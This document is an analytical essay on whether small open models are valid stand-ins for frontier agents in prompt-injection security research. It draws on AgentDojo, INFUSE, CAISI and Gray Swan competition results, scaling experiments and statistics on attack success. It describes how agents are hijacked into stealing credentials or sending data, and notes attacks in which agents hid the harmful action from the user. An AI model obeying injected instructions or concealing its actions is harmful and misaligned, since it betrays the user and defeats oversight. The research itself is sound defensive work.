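# Small open models as stand-ins for frontier agents in security research

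## What does it mean for a small open model to stand in for a frontier agent?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model acts on them as if they came from its user or developer. The attack matters more now that companies have turned language models into agents that send emails, move money and run code. But much of the research uses models far smaller than those in leading commercial agents.

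A small open model has up to about 14 billion parameters (the trained numbers that fix its behaviour) and runs on a single graphics card. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, run the model and alter it. A frontier agent is one of the most capable current models, equipped with tools and acting on a user's behalf. When a researcher tests the small model to learn about the frontier agent, the small model is the stand-in and the frontier agent is the target. Whether this works depends a good deal on what the researcher wants to conclude.

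### How an agent reads

An agent works in a loop. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual pattern. The model receives a system message that sets out its role and tools, followed by the user's task. It reasons about the next step, calls a tool with particular arguments, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes.

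Before the model reads any of this, software joins the conversation into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A template puts markers between the parts to show, for example, where the user's turn begins or where a tool's output ends. Only these markers separate the developer's instructions from the body of a stranger's email, and the model processes both in the same way. Databases once had a similar weakness, but a modern database engine can treat a value as data whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such mechanism, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025.

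In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it, and the system complies. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in something the system will later read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the input and tries to override the developer's instructions. In jailbreaking, the attacker is usually the user, who wants the model to produce content that its safety training forbids. Injection against an agent is harder to achieve than a jailbreak, because the agent has to call the right tools with the right arguments rather than just produce forbidden text. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls indirect injection against agents "agent hijacking".

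### How AgentDojo scores an attack

The typical test is *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, which simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has dummy data and tools that read or change it. A test case combines a user task, such as summarising the day's appointments, with an attacker's goal, called the injection task, such as forwarding a security code from the inbox to an outside address. The environment also has placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in a calendar entry. The attack text goes into the placeholders that the agent has to read to do the user task.

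When the agent stops, ordinary code checks the environment to see, for example, whether an email was sent or money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Within each environment, every user task is paired with every injection task. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases, and the four environments together have 629.

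Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and AgentDojo measures it both with and without an attack. Both measures are necessary because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks without an attack and 50% under attack, and it carried out the attacker's task in 48% of cases (±4 points).

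A third measure, success within k attempts, is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It accounts for the variation in language models' outputs, which means an attack that fails once may work on a later try. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the average success rate on five injection tasks against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success in every case, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of the cases. Some cases evidently resisted every attempt, so a single average can combine cases that are easy to attack with cases that are hard.

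### Why researchers use small open models

The strongest reason to use an open model as a stand-in is access to its parameters, which commercial services don't expose. Researchers can use the parameters to compute gradients, which show how a change to each input token would shift the model's output. Some automated attacks depend on gradients, and Hofer and colleagues had to extend AgentDojo to load open models for this purpose. Researchers also need the parameters to test defences that retrain the model and to study what happens inside it.

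Cost is another reason to use small open models. Debenedetti and colleagues put the cost of a full run of the 629 cases on GPT-4o at about US$35. A study of ten attacks against five defences, with three repeats, needs 150 runs and would therefore cost over $5,000. Open models typically carry no fee per use, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out, but the larger ones need hardware that many university groups lack, so researchers prefer small ones. A fairly typical study, *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), uses ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

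Open models also make experiments easier to repeat, because a downloaded model stays as it is. *INFUSE* (2026), an injection benchmark, records the exact revision of every open model it runs. Commercial models change, sometimes without notice, and companies retire them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 with the same products three months later, which found that scores at recognising prime numbers had shifted by as much as 60%. Nobody can now rerun the GPT-3.5 half, because both versions are gone. A commercial product may also wrap its model in hidden instructions and filters, so an outsider cannot tell which part stopped an attack.

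The same model can behave differently depending on how it is stored. To fit a model onto a modest graphics card, people often quantise it, which means storing its parameters at lower precision. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret key to guard and attacked each version 1,000 times. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, revealed the key in 21% of attempts at full precision, 10% at 8 bits and 32% at 2 bits.

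Finally, a local model puts nobody else at risk. *INFUSE* runs its attacks in isolated sandboxes, which stolen data cannot leave. Attacking a live service can harm other people or get the researcher into trouble. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that the terms of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage such work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safe harbours that would keep legitimate testers from losing their accounts.

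These are good reasons to experiment on small open models, and Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use open weights wherever they can. But being able to study one model closely doesn't show that another behaves the same way. Evertz and colleagues use the term "surrogate fallacy" for generalizing from one model to another without evidence. They reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found the fallacy in all or part of 34, only five of which discussed it. Some authors are more careful. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detectors, used two small models for lack of computing power and warns that its results may not hold for other sizes or families.

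### Five claims a small model might support

"The result carries over" can mean at least five things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

The most literal claim is about level, meaning that an attack that succeeds 40% of the time on the stand-in also succeeds about 40% of the time on the target. This is the least promising of the five claims. In the original AgentDojo tests, the same attack succeeded between 1% and 48% of the time across ten models. The success rate also depends on the attacker's effort. In CAISI's tests, the strongest static attack, written in advance and used unchanged, hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases, while an adaptive attack, developed against that model, hijacked it in 81%.

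A claim about ranking is weaker, because it only requires that attack A beat attack B, or that model X be safer than model Y, whatever the exact rates. On GPT-4o, one way of wording an injection did about ten times as well as three older ones, and a researcher might hope to find the same order on other models. Checking this requires testing a panel of models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo to see whether security comparisons stay stable when the test conditions change. Outsiders can't check some rankings at all, because only the developer can run a gradient-based attack directly on a closed model.

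A claim about a defence is usually that it lowers the attack success rate, perhaps by a certain amount. A small model may match a frontier agent in the direction of this change but not in its size. SecAlign, which trains a model to disregard injected instructions, is an encouraging case. In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), it brought Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B to the same security score, 99.3%, though both models come from Meta.

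Similar behaviour in a small model and a frontier agent is weak evidence for a claim about why an attack or defence works. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, and measured how strongly each leaned towards its answer and how far deleting each sentence in turn moved that leaning. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the leaning of one typically accounted for 67% of the variation in the other's, but the figure for the effect of deleting sentences was 40%. So the models agreed on the answers more than on the reasons. This gap narrows among questions with the same correct answer and reverses where both models answer correctly, so part of it arises because both models get easy questions right. Attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives each part of its input, were very similar across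 the open models but predicted almost nothing about which sentences changed the answer. That is a bigger problem for anyone who studies injection by looking inside small models.

The last claim is transfer, meaning that an attack text found on the stand-in also works on the target. Unlike the other claims, this one can be proved for a given text by a single success on the target. The relative robustness of the two models seems to matter. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

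### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tests a defence against one fixed set of attacks on a small open model, and is later able to repeat the test on a frontier agent.

| | Success without defence | Success with defence | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model | 40% | 4% | 36 | 90% |
| Frontier agent | 4% | 3% | 1 | 25% |

The small model's absolute rates do not transfer to the frontier agent. Without the defence, the small model's rate is off by a factor of ten. With the defence, the two models nearly agree, at 4% and 3%, so a researcher who compared only the defended versions might think the small model was an excellent stand-in.

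The size of the effect also doesn't carry over from the small model to the frontier agent, whether it is measured in percentage points, as a relative fall or in odds. The small model's attack success rate fell by 36 points, which is impossible for an agent that starts at 4%. The same relative fall, 90%, would have taken the frontier agent to 0.4%, but its rate stayed higher than that. The defence divides the odds of a successful attack by 16 on the small model and by about 1.3 on the frontier agent.

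The direction of the defence's effect carries over to the frontier agent, but only just. If each frontier rate comes from one pass through AgentDojo's 629 cases, the fall from 4% to 3% means about 19 successes instead of 25. If we treat the two passes as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a three-point improvement to a one-point deterioration. A researcher would need roughly 5,300 cases in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point effect. The practical value is also doubtful, because an attacker with 25 independent tries at 3% each would succeed in up to 53% of cases, compared with 64% without the defence.

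One set of attacks cannot show whether attacks rank in the same order on the small model and the frontier agent. Nothing in the table rules out a second set that succeeds 25% of the time on the undefended small model and 9% on the undefended frontier agent, which would be weaker than the first set on the small model but stronger on the frontier agent.

How the defence works is unclear. It may teach a model to ignore commands inside tool outputs, in which case the frontier agent had little to gain because its developer had already taught it to do so. Or it may make the small model so bad at using its tools that it can't complete any task, including the attacker's. Utility figures would help to tell these explanations apart, but the table has none. The table also doesn't show whether the same attacks succeed on both models. The 4% of cases that succeed on the frontier agent might all be among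 the 40% that succeed on the small model, or none of them might be. Finding out would require comparing the results case by case.

### The assumption underneath

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a more exact way to put the problem. They start from a model's training recipe, written ψ, which covers everything its makers control: architecture, data, size, later training and so on. A treatment a is a change whose effect the researcher wants to know, and y is the outcome. The effect of the treatment under that recipe is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it:

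τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Their treatments are mostly changes to training, so a defence that retrains the model fits directly, and one that wraps a finished model fits with a small extension. If a is the defence and y is attack success, τ in the invented example is −36 points for the small model and −1 point for the frontier agent.

An experiment of this kind can go wrong in four ways. Statistical validity means that the estimate is reliable given the sample size, and the one-point fall on 629 cases does poorly by that standard. Internal validity means that the treatment caused the difference. Small open models are at their best here, because a researcher can run the same model on the same cases and change only the defence. Construct validity means that the treatment and the outcome capture what the question was about. König and colleagues cite privacy researchers who train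 a finished model repeatedly on private text, as a substitute that takes less compute than including that text in the original training, and so overestimate how much the model leaks. In injection research, the corresponding doubt is whether success in a simulated office measures the security of a deployed product.

External validity is the one that stand-ins put at risk. If ψ′ is the recipe of the stand-in, the researcher is assuming that

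τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

or in words, that the treatment has the same effect on both models. Levels may differ as long as the differences match, which is why a claim about a defence can hold where a claim about level fails. With success rates the two are not fully separate, though. A rate cannot fall below zero, so whenever the target starts lower than the size of the fall on the stand-in, the equation fails by arithmetic alone. König and colleagues also allow for a weaker assumption, that the effect changes with size in a predictable way, but a researcher can fit such a trend only by testing several sizes. And they are firm that experiments on stand-ins cannot show by themselves whether the results carry over. Somebody has to run larger models to find out.

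Their discussion mostly concerns the favourable case, where a developer trains a smaller model using its own recipe. Results from such models can carry over very well. The developers of one 67-billion-parameter model accurately predicted its performance from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. Predictions fail much more often when the recipe changes along with the size, as it nearly always does in injection research. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on different data from GPT or Claude and put it through different later training, so a researcher who uses it to draw conclusions about a commercial agent is generalizing across both size and recipe. The SecAlign result covers only the difference in size.

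It is hard to say whether generalizing across model sizes or across model families is riskier. Chlenski and colleagues found that models from the same family did not always agree. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o matched each other's answers more closely than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen did. The smallest Qwen, with half a billion parameters, did not match any other model well, including the larger Qwen models. These results hint that size can matter more than family, at least for yes-or-no questions about a passage, a task very different from hijacking an agent.

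A researcher can test the effect of size separately by running a larger model from the stand-in's family. The effect of the training recipe is harder to isolate. Developers of commercial models routinely keep even parameter counts secret, so when Llama 70B and a commercial agent respond differently to the same attack, the cause could be size, training, or a filter that nobody outside the company knows about.

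## Are larger models more or less susceptible to injection?

In some experiments, larger models are more susceptible to injection than smaller ones, and in others they are less susceptible. Increasing a model's size has some effects that raise susceptibility and others that lower it, and how the developer trained the model often matters more than its size. This makes it hard to estimate a frontier agent's susceptibility by fitting a trend to results from a few small models.

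### The early results

Early evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 submissions, including one that tested prompt injection. The model had to repeat or capitalise sentences, and the prompt gave a few worked examples and told it not to follow any instructions in the sentences ahead. The last sentence contained a command, which the model was supposed to copy rather than obey.

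The contest compared models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³. The smallest models did badly because they couldn't do the copying task. Performance improved until about 10²¹ operations and then got worse in every model series. McKenzie and colleagues think the models first learned to continue the pattern in the examples and then, with more compute, began to follow the injected command. The worst scores among the large models came from series that developers had trained further on human ratings, which fits this explanation.

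The score was the probability a model gave to the correct next words, so it didn't measure whether the model obeyed. A model that merely became more confident in a wrong answer would also score worse.

The turning point, about 10²¹ training operations, is also low by current standards. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with a billion parameters reaches that point after about 170 billion tokens. By Meta's account, Llama 3.1 8B trained on some 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10²³ operations. The small models in today's injection research are therefore hundreds of times past the point where the contest's models started to get worse. Comparisons of compute across model families are rough, but the contest is not good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model is too weak to be hijacked.

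Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in a more practical task, translating questions between English and several other languages. They prefixed each question with an instruction to answer it instead. Every correct translation ended in a question mark, so they counted the outputs that did.

OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they translated from English into German and French, accuracy peaked at the second or third of the four sizes and then dropped sharply. Two later OpenAI models, which Sun and Miceli-Barone treat as the same size as the largest of these, reversed the drop. Llama 2 also got worse with size when translating into English, but this decline mostly disappeared when the prompt included one worked example. The chat version of Llama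 2 got worse and then better as size increased.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, can't be the whole explanation. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest it as a cause, along with training on computer code, but OpenAI had also tuned the InstructGPT models to follow instructions, and they still got worse with size.

They also found that models answered questions instead of translating them more often when the source text was in English, the main language in their training data. They describe this as another form of inverse scaling, in training data rather than parameters. However, the models also did this without an injection. The injected instruction lowered average accuracy by 24.5 points from English into German and by 27.5 points from German into English, so it was no more effective when the source text was in English.

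### Why size works both ways

For an injection to succeed, the model has to understand the injected text well enough to carry it out, and it has to treat that text as an instruction it should follow. Larger models are better at the first, which makes attacks more likely to succeed. They may also be better at keeping track of whose instruction they are reading, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. In symbols:

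P(success) = P(able) × P(obeys | able)

Suppose three models from one family, ordered from smallest to largest, can carry out 20%, 90% and 98% of an attacker's instructions, and obey 90%, 80% and 30% of the ones they can carry out. Attacks would succeed about 18%, 72% and 29% of the time. A researcher who tested only the two smaller models would conclude that larger models are more susceptible to injection, and one who tested only the two larger models would conclude the opposite.

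Small models may recognise whose instruction they are reading. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Given one command that the user wanted carried out and another that was only part of a text to summarise, the classifier identified the command to carry out about 92% of the time, even when formatting cues were misleading. Models of this size therefore contain the information but often obey the wrong text anyway. Larger models may differ mainly in how much they act on that information.

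### Comparing sizes within a family

Comparing models from the same family is the cleanest way to study the effect of size. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, did this with models that rank documents for a search engine. They first recorded which document a model chose, then planted an injection in one it had not chosen and checked whether the model switched to that document. One attack told the model to choose the document, and the other redefined what counted as relevant. They tested each model on up to 4,096 cases per condition.

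The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched to the planted document, with the injection at the document's end.

| Model | Told to choose it, out of four documents | Relevance redefined, out of two documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 71% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73% | 3% |
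| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90% | 95% |

Larger models were usually more vulnerable to injection. In Google's Gemma family, nearly all of the increase came between 1B and 12B parameters, and one of the two rates fell beyond that size. Vulnerability varied less predictably with size in the Qwen models. When the attack redefined relevance, the 0.6B model switched in 75% of cases, the 1.7B model in 3%, and the 14B model in nearly all. A researcher who tested only the 1.7B and 8B models would have thought this attack almost harmless.

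In the same experiments, size hardly mattered for Flan-T5, an older Google family with a different architecture. Its 0.8 and 3 billion parameter versions both switched in fewer than 8% of cases in every test. Without an attack, the larger version ranked documents exactly as well as Llama 3.1 8B, so poor ranking ability doesn't explain its resistance. Under attack, its ranking quality didn't drop, while Llama's fell by more than half.

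But a ranker, unlike an agent, has no tools, and the attacker only wants it to choose a different document, which is easy to achieve. Yu and colleagues ran a test slightly closer to an agent's situation, replacing harmless data in the model's input with attack text. They ran 480 prompts, built from 40 attack texts, on five sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Accuracy on clean prompts | Attack success rate |
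|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (4-bit) | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

Among the Qwen models, attack success rises with size up to 7 billion parameters and then dips at 14 billion, but the dip is weak evidence that the larger model is less susceptible. Even if all 480 prompts were attacks, the 95% interval for the change from 7B to 14B would run from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 2, treating the two runs as independent. Yu and colleagues also had to store the 14B model at 4-bit precision to fit it on one graphics card, and Evertz and colleagues had found that lower precision alone could move Llama 3.1 8B's rate by 10 points in either direction. The evidence for a difference between Qwen 7B and Llama 8B is much stronger. The two are almost the same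 size and equally accurate on clean prompts, yet their attack success rates differ by 20 points, more than the full range across the Qwen sizes.

*INFUSE* compares model sizes within three open families, using agents that do real work at a command line. Attacks succeeded less often against the larger model in Llama (29.9% of runs on Llama 3.2 3B, 22.0% on Llama 3.1 8B) and Gemma (18.7% on Gemma 3 12B, 13.8% on Gemma 3 27B). In Qwen 2.5 they succeeded more often against the larger model, with rates of 20.9% at 14 billion parameters and 25.7% at 32 billion. The Gemma result is consistent with the ranking experiment, where the steep increase was over by 12 billion parameters, but it could not have been used to predict the direction in Qwen.

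### Injections from real web pages

Researchers wrote or chose the attacks in all of these tests. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injections that people had already put online. Many came from site owners who wanted to deter or expose AI crawlers. They picked 100 distinct examples and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each page in four formats, from plain text to the raw server response. They checked the answers from all 5,200 runs by hand.

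| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open (up to 8B) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium open (8B–70B) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large open (70B and over) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Here the small models were the most susceptible, especially on plain text, where they followed 8% of injections. Some models could not handle long inputs and gave no usable answer, so they could not follow the injections. Excluding those runs raises the small models' overall rate to 5.0% but doesn't change the order of susceptibility.

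The larger models also pointed out injections more often, as one would expect if they were better at telling whose instruction they were reading. In six runs, however, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

These injections were crude and weren't aimed at any particular model. Newer models have probably seen many like them in training, which could explain why size seems to help here, though it hurt the document rankers. It might also explain why the large models did slightly worse than the medium ones, since the large group includes Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, while the medium models are mostly newer.

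### Commercial models in INFUSE

Small models do not stand out as easier to hijack in *INFUSE*, a benchmark that runs them alongside commercial models. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a program, and 56 attacks that try to steal credentials, corrupt data or install a back door. The agent issues one command at a time inside a sandbox, and the injections appear in places such as files, file names or terminal output. A language model reads the log of each run and decides whether the injection influenced the agent. Fixed checks separately look for evidence such as a stolen file or a changed password.

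Across 26,220 runs without defences, the average attack success rate judged from the logs was 20.4% for the five small open models and 19.2% for the 12 commercial models. Under the fixed checks, the commercial models had the higher average, at 16.8% compared with 12.7%. Rates varied much more among the commercial models than between the two groups.

| Model | Attack success, judged from log | Attack success, fixed checks | User tasks completed without attack |
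|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6% | 15.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | 18.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% |

GPT-5 was three times as susceptible as GPT-5-Nano, a lighter model from the same generation. According to the log analysis, GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions for a legitimate step in the job and carried them out along with the user's task. It still completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs. GPT-5-Nano's rate may be lower partly because it completes fewer tasks of any kind. A spending limit cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, so its rate, the lowest of all, is misleading.

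Models that took more steps on clean tasks tended to have higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.5). Within a single model, however, attacks were no more likely to succeed in longer runs. So the number of steps doesn't seem to be the cause, and may only reflect some other difference between the models.

The judge behind these figures, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the models under test, agreed only moderately with human reviewers, and tended to miss successful attacks. The results are also specific to one piece of agent software. When the researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, 22% succeeded again, and the models that had been most vulnerable weren't always the most vulnerable in the new setting. Some of that drop would have happened in the original software too, since an attack that works once can fail on a second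 try.

### Two public competitions

A fixed set of attacks might suit some models better than others. In a public competition, people can adapt their attacks to the model in front of them. Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run two large ones with support from AI developers and government institutes. The first was the Agent Red Teaming challenge in March and April 2025, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. The second was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the subject of Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

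| | Agent Red Teaming challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Type of attack | direct and indirect | indirect only |

Participants in the 2025 challenge tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

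The organisers then compared the models' attack success rates with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat safer, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* puts at ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack. Letting a model reason for longer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

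The Arena had a stricter test for success. The attacker controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a file, and had to make the agent take a harmful action without showing any sign of it in its final reply to the user. Attackers could see the whole conversation up to that point, which a real attacker usually couldn't. The organisers hid the models' names and asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run around their models.

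Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini in all 37. These rates depend on who was attacking and how hard they tried, so they are weak evidence of the danger to a deployed product. They are more useful for comparing models, because most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it.

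### What 13 models can show

Dziemian and colleagues also compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The correlation was −0.31, so higher-scoring models were a little safer on average. If there were no relationship, chance would still produce a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten (p = 0.3).

This result is easy to misread as proof that capability doesn't matter. A confidence interval shows how little 13 models can establish. The usual method converts the correlation r to a quantity z whose sampling error is close to normal:

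z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = −0.31 and n = 13, z is −0.32 and its standard error is 0.316. The 95% interval for z is −0.94 to 0.30, which converts to a correlation of about −0.74 to 0.29.

At one end of that interval, capability would account for more than half of the variation in attack success, while at the other, more capable models would be slightly easier to hijack. With only 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant, and a researcher would need around 80 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31. These figures are optimistic, because the method assumes independent data points and the 13 models come from only nine developers.

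*INFUSE* reports a similar correlation, −0.28, between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If this was calculated from the 16 models plotted in the paper, the 95% confidence interval is −0.68 to 0.25. The results of both studies are consistent with capability making models moderately less susceptible to injection, but also with it having no effect.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that model family and training recipe matter more than capability. They point to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond but had attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kimi K2 can't read images and so skipped the tasks that involved operating a computer from screenshots, where Gemini's rate was 16.2%. The conclusion is still plausible, since the Claude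 and GPT-5 models have similarly low attack success rates, and it agrees with the 20-point gap between Qwen 7B and Llama 8B.

### The order within one vendor's models

Comparing models from a single vendor removes some of the differences in training. In the Arena, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but Opus is the most capable and expensive of the three and Haiku the lightest, so the larger models were probably less susceptible.

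Much of this difference comes from the requirement that the agent hide what it did. For Opus, 24% of the attempts that made the agent take the harmful action also passed the test of its final reply, compared with 37% for Sonnet and 42% for Haiku. Dividing each overall success rate by this share suggests that Opus took the harmful action in roughly 2.1% of attempts, Sonnet in 2.7% and Haiku in 3.1%. The order is the same, but Haiku is only about one and a half times as susceptible as Opus by this measure, compared with more than two and a half times by overall success rate. The narrower gap is more relevant to security researchers who care about stolen data whether or not the user finds out.

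The models' settings also differed. Haiku ran with reasoning on, while Opus and Sonnet ran with it off. In a later test on Kimi K2, reasoning made attacks somewhat less likely to succeed. If it has the same effect on Claude, the true gap between Haiku and the larger models is wider than the one measured in the Arena.

Larger models from other vendors aren't always safer. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-5-Nano, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was less safe than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The benchmark doesn't show how size affects Claude's safety, because the Haiku and Sonnet models it tested come from different generations and the spending limit affected Sonnet. A researcher therefore can't assume that a vendor's best model is at least as safe as its cheapest one.

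### Size, openness and age

Small models in this research are nearly always open. The leading closed models are presumably large, but they are also recent, and the companies that make them have a commercial reason to train against injection. To separate the effect of size from these other differences, researchers would need to compare small and large models, both open and closed, from the same period.

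Differences in age make it hard to isolate the effect of size, even among open models. Qwen3 4B had an attack success rate of 10.4% in *INFUSE*, half that of Qwen 2.5 14B, but it is both smaller and a generation newer. Newer models are not always less susceptible, either. GPT-5.4 was less susceptible than GPT-5 when judged from the logs, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was more than twice as susceptible as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When models in the 2025 challenge were compared by release date, their capabilities had improved much faster than their resistance to attack.

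The Arena helps to separate the effect of size from that of openness, because its open models were very large. They included a Llama model that Meta had trained to resist injection (70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (235 billion), DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). All four were more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT-5 models. Participants found successful attacks against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario where it was tested. When the organisers reran a collection of successful attacks on all the models, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

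The three largest of these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their total parameter counts may overstate their effective size. This is unlikely to explain their vulnerability. In the document-ranking tests, Yin and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model of this type with 30 billion total parameters was about as easy to attack as an ordinary one with 32 billion.

A very large model can still be easy to hijack. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were probably harder to hijack because of how they were trained, though the Arena can't show which part of the training made the difference. Vendors' filters don't explain the gap, since the organisers had asked for them to be off. Openness doesn't explain it either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is closed and had the highest attack success rate of all.

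The Arena had no open model below 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't directly show how a small open model would compare. But it suggests that a researcher studying Claude or GPT-5 may gain little by replacing an 8-billion-parameter stand-in with an open model 30 times larger. The larger model, though closer to the target in size, could still respond to attacks very differently.

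## When does a small model resist an attack only because it cannot carry it out?

A low attack success rate can mean that a model ignores injected instructions, or that it tries to follow them and fails. Small open models fail at many tasks, so they often fail at the attacker's tasks too. A researcher who mistakes this failure for resistance may conclude that an attack is harmless when a more skilled agent would carry it out.

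Success depends on both obedience and ability, and researchers can measure these more easily in the order in which they come into play. The agent first adopts the attacker's goal, which means that it starts acting on it, and then executes the goal, which means that it finishes what the attacker wanted:

P(success) = P(adopts) × P(executes | adopts)

### A worked example

Suppose a small model adopts the attacker's goal in 60% of cases and carries it out in 30% of those, while a large model adopts it in 20% of cases and carries it out in 95% of those.

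| | Adopts | Executes once adopted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Large model | 20% | 95% | 19% |
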